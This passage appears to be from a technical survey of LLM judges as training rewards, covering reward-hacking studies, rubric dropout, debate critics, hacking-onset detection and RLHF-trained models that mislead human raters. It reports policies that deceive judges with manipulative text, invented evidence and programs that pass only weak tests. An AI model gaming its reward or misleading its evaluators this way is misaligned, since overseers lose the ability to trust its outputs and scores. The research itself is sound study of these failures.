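When the two judges disagree about an output, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of outputs, their error rates must add up to at least 30%. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the judges are right, because they also agree when an output fools them both.

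The trend in the gap matters more than its size. A reference judge that always scores ten points too low creates a gap, but its score still rises as outputs improve. However, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reasoning fails if the reference judge's bias changes with the outputs. For instance, if the judge penalizes bulleted lists more than people do, its score could fall as the policy writes more of them, even if human readers see no decline.

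### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) used this design to test whether judges that reason before scoring are safer to train against. The reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored outputs from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters to match its scores on about 164,000 examples. They trained some of these judges to give a score immediately. They trained others to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to train them to match its scores.

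The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general user requests, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The next table compares each judge's initial agreement (Krippendorff's α) with the reference judge to the reference judge's later evaluation of the trained policies.

| Training judge | Initial agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores late in training |
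|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the reference judge | 0.897 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, not shown the reference judge's reasoning | 0.851 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, not shown the reference judge's reasoning | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 0.859 | High |
| 8B, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 0.893 | High |

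Initial agreement barely predicted the outcome. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, and policies still exploited it. The two kinds of 4B reasoning judge differed by less than 0.01 in agreement but had opposite results. Policies took longer to exploit larger judges without reasoning, but they eventually exploited every one. A KL penalty didn't prevent exploitation of the 14B judge at any of the four weights tried.

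The policies trained with the last two judges scored well by deceiving the reference judge too, so a developer looking only at the scores would wrongly conclude that those judges had solved the problem. The policies' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. When the researchers read over 100 outputs from one of the policies, they found that it consistently failed to do the task and included text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. The judge's instructions already required very low scores for manipulative outputs, and the researchers rewrote them several times to target this strategy, without success.

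The deception also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On the creative-writing prompts, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.6% after training with the 4B reasoning judge. Another 8B policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8%. OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4%. On the hard prompts, most of them about programming and mathematics, the first policy scored 39.1% and the second 86.2%. The policies that started from Qwen models did much worse on the benchmark, so the method doesn't always produce deception that transfers this widely.

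These policies fooled the reference judge, while the others fooled only their training judges, probably because the successful training judges had learned to reason like the reference judge and so had acquired its weaknesses. The reasoning judges that never saw its reasoning didn't lead policies to the same trick. If this is right, making a training judge more like the reference judge can remove the gap without making the outputs any better. It also complicates the paper's finding that judges that reasoned at greater length produced policies with higher reference scores, since the highest reference scores in this experiment came from deception.

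A judge's initial accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful it is for training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small policies on medical and scientific questions. The judge either decided whether an answer met each criterion or rated the answer on each criterion from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the yes-or-no decisions in all four settings, but policies trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons.

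The reason may be that GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of answers. If eight answers score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are ties. Ratings break many such ties, and a judge that distinguishes more answers may provide a more useful training signal even if it is slightly less accurate. The evidence is modest, since many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In addition, the outside grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is a larger model from the training judge's own family and may favor the same kinds of answers.

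### How policies exploit rubric judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) examined which individual criteria a policy gets credit for as its score rises. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge considered met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference judge.

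Before training, the researchers compared possible training judges with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained policy's answers to 2,000 questions:

| Judge | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
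| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The "wrongly credited" figures are shares of all verdicts, although the paper calls them false-positive rates. A false-positive rate is usually the share of unmet criteria that the grader marks as met. The untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria by weight and 30% of the scientific ones, so GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate by the usual definition was higher, roughly 14% in medicine and 28% in science.

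The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, which is why developers still use judges like it.

#### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the policy answer the same 300 test questions. They took the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and checked how many of these new credits the panel rejected:

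exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. Requiring unanimous rejection makes this a cautious measure, provided the panel is right.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The judge with higher initial agreement was therefore the safer one here. But these two judges differed in agreement by 9 to 16 points, whereas most of those in the Meta and Yale study were within a few points of each other. Initial agreement seems useful for ruling out a bad judge, but not for choosing between good ones.

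A policy's answers vary from one checkpoint to the next even if it is learning nothing, so some criteria will gain credit and others will lose it by chance, and some of the gains will be errors. An initial rate of 39% therefore doesn't mean that 39% of what the policy had learned was exploitation. The rate can also rise because real improvement has stopped and no longer adds correct new credits. That may explain part of the climb in medicine, where the panel's score leveled off about halfway through, but not all of it, because GPT-4o-mini's own score continued to rise.

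Mahmoud and colleagues also trained policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini in medicine. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The experiments on mathematics couldn't establish whether exploitation depends on a judge's own quality or on its lead over the policy. Here the judge stayed the same and exploitation didn't get worse with more capable policies, which is some evidence that exploitation depends on the judge's own quality. The evidence would be stronger if the largest policy had clearly been better than GPT-4o-mini at the task.

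#### What the judges wrongly credited

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a judge might give credit for two symptoms when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim the criterion required.

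GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both models and changed little during training. No single kind of error became dominant, unlike in the mathematics runs with planted flaws, where the flaw with the highest exposure took over the policy's answers. These errors are ordinary oversights, much like the judges' acceptance of fluent wrong solutions to math problems, so a developer who searched the outputs for strange or manipulative text would miss them.

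#### An outside benchmark

The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained policy scored 0.214. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

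The decline under GPT-4o-mini cancels about a fifth of the earlier gain (the paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%). So by this measure, training against a weak judge still produced a much better model than no training. However, the second half of the run made the model worse, and GPT-4o-mini's scores did not show this.

#### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, is how far the policy's ordinary answers are from the answers it writes when given the rubric.

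At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each test question. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds these answers with the rubric and without it:

self-internalization gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative. If it rises from −0.9 − (−0.6) = −0.3 to −0.7 − (−0.6) = −0.1, the policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. This is a demanding target, since even the untrained policy met 75% of the medical criteria by weight when it could see them, and training against GPT-4o-mini never got it above 38% without them.

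In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap stalled or reversed partway through, even as that judge's scores kept rising. But using the gap to decide when to stop training had only a small practical benefit. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at the gap's peak left the panel score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the peak of the training judge's score. The gap also takes the rubric as given, so it can't be used to check whether the rubric describes a good answer.

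### When the judge applies a bad rubric correctly

That was a serious limitation. On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge. When the panel of three models graded both models' answers with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When it compared the answers without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%.

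The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a suggestion to see a doctor, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors and other faults. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing everything it might get wrong. During training, the share of content criteria that the answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of criteria for avoiding faults that they met fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and that they did not test the cause by training with rebalanced rubrics.

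Training against a better judge reduced the loss of quality but did not prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training against GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The 78.4% probably overstates the problem. The instructions for judging without a rubric told the models to count false claims, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. The trained model's answers were rather like the long list, and the original model's were rather like the shorter answer. No people compared the answers, and the decline was much smaller on HealthBench's questions (0.24 points overall). Still, the experiment points to a risk that agreement on individual criteria can't reveal, which is that a judge could match human experts on every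 criterion and yet reward answers that those experts would consider worse.

### Randomly dropping criteria

Yang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the reference judge. In the 8B medical run, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The reference score then fell from its peak of 31.2% while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

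Many criteria, such as "well-organized", appear in the rubrics for many questions, so a template that satisfies them earns a reward on almost every question. Rubric dropout removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. Answers to the same question share the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable, and the method requires no extra calls to the judge.

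Dropout makes some rewards noisier than others without changing which answers get higher rewards on average. Take two answers that are both 4 points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion worth 4 points and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers keep an average advantage of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 for the second. This difference should slow broad improvement less than it slows the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it happens.

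The table compares training without dropout and with about half the criteria dropped, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy | Test questions | Reference score, no dropout → dropout | Gap between the judges, no dropout → dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | 28.2 → 30.1 | 40.3 → 38.4 |
| 8B | ResearchQA (science) | 50.4 → 57.4 | 37.2 → 29.5 |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 → 26.2 | 46.9 → 44.4 |
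| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 → 43.7 | 46.6 → 43.2 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 → 16.3 | 50.0 → 52.5 |
| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 → 37.8 | 48.1 → 43.9 |

Dropout reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. The best result was for the 8B policy in science, where the gap shrank by about a fifth. Even there, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. The peaks hardly differed, so dropout is most useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop training. The difference persisted when the researchers trained the 8B policies for longer.

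Most of these figures come from a single run. Only the 4B policy in medicine was run twice with the same dropout, and the second run scored 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The medical gains of two or three points could therefore be chance, but the 7-point gain in science is harder to explain that way.

Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears entirely only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together. This raised the reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. The largest gain appears against one of the two 4B medical runs but disappears against the other.

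### Adding a critic

Debate training gives the judge help finding mistakes. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one copy of the policy solved a problem and another wrote a critique of the solution. The judge read both and decided whether the solution was correct. If the judge's votes gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so the critic gained whenever it persuaded the judge to reject a solution. The policy learned both roles, while the judge stayed fixed.

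Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to whether solutions were correct. Its written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, although its weights had not changed. With a critic, the relationship stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the difference between the peak without a critic and the peak with rewards based on the true answers:

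(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers usually have no answer key they could use to decide when to stop training. Some of that stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training alone could delay reward hacking, though it wouldn't obviously raise the peak.

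A critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew long and persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique partly made up for the judge's weakness.

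All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the researchers could check the outcomes of debates against the correct answers. For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether debate would also help on tasks without clear answers. It may not, because a judge of an essay or of medical advice has less to check the arguments against when both sides are persuasive.

### Detecting when hacking starts

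A developer who can't prevent reward hacking could still stop training when it begins. Testing a method for detecting this requires runs in which the starting point is known. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such runs with a testbed called CHERRL, which adds a known bias to an ordinary judge's score:

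training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the output has a certain feature

The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained a 4B Qwen3 policy with each bias on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring outputs passed set thresholds.

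Across the six runs, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began sooner when the exploited feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones early in training. On HealthBench, phrases of blessing were equally common in both, and the policy began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy began exploiting it only at step 460. This fits the causal form of Goodhart's law, because a feature that accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them. The pattern held on both datasets, but six runs are too few to establish it firmly.

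The researchers then gave a language-model agent the training logs, without the ordinary judge's separate scores or any information about the bias. The agent compared early and late outputs, formed a hypothesis about what had changed and searched for the step where the change began. The best version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average. Its estimates were within 16 steps in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the policy adopted the rewarded format only gradually. General coding agents with the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Simple monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking completely in three of the runs.

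This is encouraging for a developer who can't afford a reference judge. But the comparison included only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The planted features are also easy to see once someone looks for them. An answer that contains self-praise is much easier to spot than one that names only two symptoms when the rubric requires three.

### Errors that both judges share

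The CHERRL runs also include a case in which an outside judge did not detect the damage. After ordinary training on the instruction-following data, the policy scored 33.3 on IFBench, which uses programs to check whether a model has followed its instructions. After training with the bias toward self-praise, it scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, the policy trained with the bias scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shared some of the preferences that the policy had learned to exploit.

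In the Meta and Yale study, the reference judge failed more completely, giving very high scores to policy outputs that didn't do what the user had asked. The researchers discovered this only by reading the outputs, and GPT-4.1's verdicts on Arena-Hard would not have revealed it either.

Panels are supposed to reduce this risk, and Mahmoud and colleagues compared theirs with human experts. The comparison used answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, with about 3,200 expert verdicts on individual criteria in each of two fields, medicine and science. The researchers measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on the criteria that experts judged met and on those they judged unmet. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

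The panel therefore agreed with the experts no better than GPT-OSS-120B, one of the judges it was checking. It rejected 15% to 28% of the new credits from GPT-OSS-120B, but some of those rejections may have been wrong. The finding about GPT-4o-mini is more secure because that judge agreed with the experts less than the panel did.

The panel's members also agreed much more with one another than with the experts. Each matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Agreement with the experts was measured by macro-F1 and on different answers, but the gap suggests that the three models make many of the same mistakes. If so, a unanimous verdict from the panel is not much stronger evidence than a verdict from one of its members.

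The two older models whose answers the experts graded had also not been trained to satisfy these rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show how well the panel grades the policy's answers after hundreds of steps of optimization.

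## Human ratings of outputs from trained models

Few studies have had people grade a trained policy's outputs and compared those grades with an automated judge's, because researchers use automated judges to avoid the expense of human rating.

### Summaries optimized against a reward model

The best-known case is older than LLM judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers had people choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, trained a reward model to predict these choices, and then used reinforcement learning to train policies to score well on the reward model. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

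To test how much optimization the reward model could withstand, the researchers trained a series of policies with different KL penalties and asked people to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. People liked the summaries more after light optimization but less after heavier optimization, even though the reward model predicted they would keep improving. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall using a larger model in place of human raters.

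The far end of this curve is extreme, with one policy reaching a KL divergence of 250 from the original, compared with only 10 for best-of-60,000. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy was trained more moderately, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for length.

KL distance from the original policy was also a poor way to compare quality across methods. When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, people rated their summaries about equally good, even though reinforcement learning had moved further from the original policy. The same distance may therefore reduce quality under one method but not the other.

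#### Agreement before and after

The same study reports agreement before and after training. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. When people compared two summaries from the untrained policies, the one they preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. On pairs from the trained policy, this fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Agreement between people's choices and another measure, the probability that the original model assigns to a summary, also fell to 50% or below.

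The policy had not been trained to score well on either measure, so both lost their small advantage over guessing only because the outputs had changed. The reward models still agreed with people on 62% of the pairs of summaries from the trained policy, which suggests that the summaries differed enough in quality to tell apart.

The reward models probably held up partly because the researchers had kept retraining them on data that included people's judgments of optimized outputs. By the paper's counts, about 12,000 of the roughly 65,000 human comparisons behind the final reward models involved summaries from policies trained against the previous version, which is the version whose curve ends in negative correlation. The study had no control without those comparisons, so it can't show how much they helped.

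### Three checks from 2026

Three recent studies compared judges with people on the outputs of trained policies, and in all three the judges mostly agreed with people.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on writing, instruction following and decision support. Four judges compared one trained 7-billion-parameter policy with its original version and preferred the trained one on 56.7% to 62.0% of prompts. The majority of three human raters preferred the trained one on 50.7%, preferred the original on 8.7%, and called the rest ties.

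In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a caregiver for simulated dementia patients. People compared its responses with those of other models. The automated judge agreed with the human majority on 81.3% of pairs and picked the opposite winner on 6.0%.

The third study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for bad ideas such as taking up smoking to stay thin. A judge rated how harmful the responses were. Its agreement with human ratings (Krippendorff's α) was 0.786, compared with 0.807 among the humans.

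| | Weng and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Eshuijs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge used in training | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-397B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Judge compared with people | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Length of training | About 800 steps | 1,000 scenarios, 10 conversations each | 300 steps |
| Human raters | 3 non-experts | 10 caregivers and experts, 3 per pair | The 3 authors |
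| Outputs rated | 150 pairs | 400 pairs | 150 responses |
| Separate measurement of agreement before training | No | No | No |

None of the studies compared human ratings with those of the judge used to train the policy. Using a different judge for evaluation is good practice, but it means that these results are about judges under much less optimization pressure. The closest to an exception is Qwen3.5-397B in the first study, a larger model related to the training judge. It favored the trained policy on 3 to 8 more of the 150 prompts than the other three judges did, a difference that could easily be chance.

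In two of the studies, the judge supplied only part of the reward. Weng and colleagues used programs to check explicit requirements such as length, and Song and colleagues based part of the reward on changes in the simulated patient's distress. These additional reward sources may have limited how much a policy could gain by exploiting the judge.

The evidence on the training judges themselves comes only from other models. Song and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 grade 2,000 conversations that their Qwen training judge had also graded. The two disagreed about safety in 47 cases (kappa 0.87). These figures are consistent only if each judge flagged about 10% of the conversations as unsafe, yet Claude flagged only 2.1% of the same policy's conversations in the main test. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Either the training judge was much stricter than Claude or one of the figures is wrong.

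#### What the agreement figures leave out

Weng and colleagues report total verdicts, but not how often the judges and people agreed on individual pairs. The majority of the four judges recorded 95 wins, 35 ties and 20 losses for the trained policy, and the human majority recorded 76, 61 and 13. These totals allow agreement on anywhere from 21 of the 150 pairs (14%) to 124 (83%). Random matching would give 43%. Weng and colleagues had the verdicts on each pair, so they could easily have reported the agreement rate.

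Overall, the judges didn't favor the trained policy much more than people did. Excluding ties, the policy won 83% of the judges' verdicts and 85% of the people's. People called more ties, perhaps because the rules differed. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted, while people saw each pair once.

But beating the original policy is an easy test. The summarization curve rises before it falls, so a policy can be well past its best and still beat the original. To detect such a decline, people would have to rate versions from several points in training.

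In the caregiver study, the 6.0% is a share of all pairs, including those that people called ties. The judge scored each response, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie for the judge if the scores differed by no more than 0.05. They chose this threshold because it was the median difference among the pairs that people had called ties, so about half of the human ties had to count as disagreements. There were 51 such disagreements, so people must have called about 102 ties, leaving about 298 pairs with a human winner. The judge picked the opposite winner in 24 of those, or 8%, which is still a good result.

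The type of disagreement is more worrying than the number. Most of the 24 cases involved a choice between a natural-sounding response and one that followed a good care strategy. The judge sometimes gave more credit for strategy and safety than people did. The training rewards also gave credit for a suitable strategy, so a longer run might produce more responses that judges rate more highly than people do. Song and colleagues don't report how many of the 24 disagreements favored the trained policy.

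The judge's kappa with the human majority was 0.64, and the raters' kappa with one another was 0.52. The comparison isn't quite fair because, as with GDPval's grader, a judge that follows the majority can exceed the raters' agreement with one another. Eshuijs and colleagues avoided this problem by holding out one rater at a time and measuring how well that rater and the judge each matched the average of the other two.

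Their overall α of 0.786 combines three quite different tasks, and pooling them spreads out the scores, which raises α. Within each task the results were more mixed:

| Task | Judge | Held-out human |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | 0.680 | 0.723 |
| General advice | 0.640 | 0.796 |
| Political questions | 0.844 | 0.767 |

These figures are noisy, with only 50 responses per task, but the judge was clearly more lenient than people about advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rated the harm of the general advice 2.5 on average, while people rated it 3.3. For the therapy chatbot, the averages were 1.7 and 2.1.

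Eshuijs and colleagues argue that this leniency cancels out because they study the difference in harm between users who reward harmful responses and users who don't. It would cancel out if the judge were equally lenient about every response. But everybody gives a completely harmless response a 1, so the judge can be lenient only about harmful ones, and it probably understates the difference. The human ratings can't show whether it does, because 142 of the 150 responses were to users who reward harmful responses.

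The study could also have compared agreement before and after training, at least roughly, by splitting the ratings by training step. Its sample included responses from throughout training, with those from the last third three times as likely to be picked.

### When people are misled too

Human ratings have served as the standard so far, but people can misjudge optimized outputs for the same reasons an automated judge can. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes an early example from a previous project, in which hired raters considered a trained model's summaries good but the researchers considered them fairly poor. For the new study, the researchers gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and monitored their work. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

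Even these raters may have shared a bias toward length with the reward model. When someone improved a summary by making it longer, people and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model both preferred the new version 89% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%. The longer versions may have been bigger improvements. If they weren't, the reward model's bias was about twice as large as the raters'.

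*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether training a model makes people worse at grading its outputs. The study used two tasks with known answers, so that the training reward, people's verdicts and the truth could be compared. In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. In the second, another 7-billion-parameter policy wrote programs.

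The reward for question answering came from a reward model trained on human judgments of either similar arguments or general chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. For programming, Wen and colleagues observed that people checking programs mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

The researchers then had 35 people with reading or writing experience grade the answers and 10 students with programming experience grade the programs. The graders had 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. They earned more for correct verdicts.

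| Task and source of the reward | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. People also didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on answers in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

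The trained policies learned to make more convincing mistakes. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence. Their incorrect programs often passed every test a grader wrote, and were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, it improved, and the policy's remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading errors.

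It is less clear how far the result extends. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Graders had only three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the policy's own argument. Even before the policy was trained, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on a choice between two answers, where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The programming result is more informative here because those graders started out better, but there were only ten of them and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

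### Agreement when both can be wrong

Like two judges, a judge and a human rater also agree when an output fools them both. If each accepts or rejects every output,

agreement = 1 − (judge's error rate) − (human's error rate) + 2 × (share of outputs on which both are wrong).

Here are four hypothetical cases:

| | Judge wrong | Human wrong | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 5% | 90% |
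| Training misleads both | 40% | 40% | 35% | 90% |
| Training misleads only the judge | 40% | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| Training misleads only the human | 10% | 40% | 5% | 60% |

If training misleads the grader and the human raters in the same way, their agreement can stay at 90% while their error rates quadruple. Human ratings would have exposed the deceptive outputs in the Meta and Yale study, which were obvious failures to a human reader. They would be much less useful for catching the convincing mistakes in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because its rewards imitated human judgment, including its weaknesses.

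Falling agreement is also ambiguous. In that experiment, people judged 68.7% of the programs correctly before training and 54.3% after. A judge that made no mistakes would have agreed with them at exactly those rates, so it would seem to have become much worse if measured, as usual, by its agreement with people.

Choosing a judge by its agreement with people can even favor the worse one. For the programs, the reward based on two easy tests had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two people (0.63). Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49, so a developer choosing between the two by agreement with people would have picked the reward based on easy tests.

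Human ratings can still be useful, since the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment also came from people. Three to five readers had settled the answers to the questions, and people had written the full sets of tests, all without a time limit. "Agreement with humans" can mean agreement with a hurried reader or with a careful one, and training can widen the difference between the two. A quick reaction may be close to what the developer cares about for a chatbot's tone, but it usually isn't for a program or a medical claim.

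The three checks from 2026 differ in how easily their raters could have been misled. Eshuijs and colleagues' raters knew what harm to look for, and encouraging someone to smoke is hard to disguise. The caregiver study used raters with relevant experience, but they read written exchanges and never saw how a real patient would react. Weng and colleagues' non-expert raters were probably the easiest to mislead. The best evidence that their policy really improved is its score on IFEval, which rose from 57.1% to 69.2%. IFEval, like IFBench, uses a program to check instruction following, though the training reward included similar checks. One third of the pairs that people rated were creative writing, which has no such test.

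## Experience in search, translation and prompt tuning

Human ratings are more plentiful in two older fields, search and machine translation. Each year, organizers of public evaluations have people assess the systems that teams enter, and many teams now build automated scorers into those systems. This evidence therefore comes from real attempts to do well in these evaluations. Its main weakness is that teams seldom enter the same system with and without the scorer, so it is often unclear how much of a disagreement between scorers and people comes from optimization.

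### A search judge inside the search engine

A search engine returns a ranked list of passages for each query. At TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, human assessors traditionally grade how relevant the passages are, and the organizers compute each system's score from the grades. A common score is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). In its simplest form, it adds up

(grade of the passage at rank i) / log₂(i + 1)

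over the list, then divides by the highest total that any list could reach. Relevant passages count for more near the top, and a perfect list scores 1.

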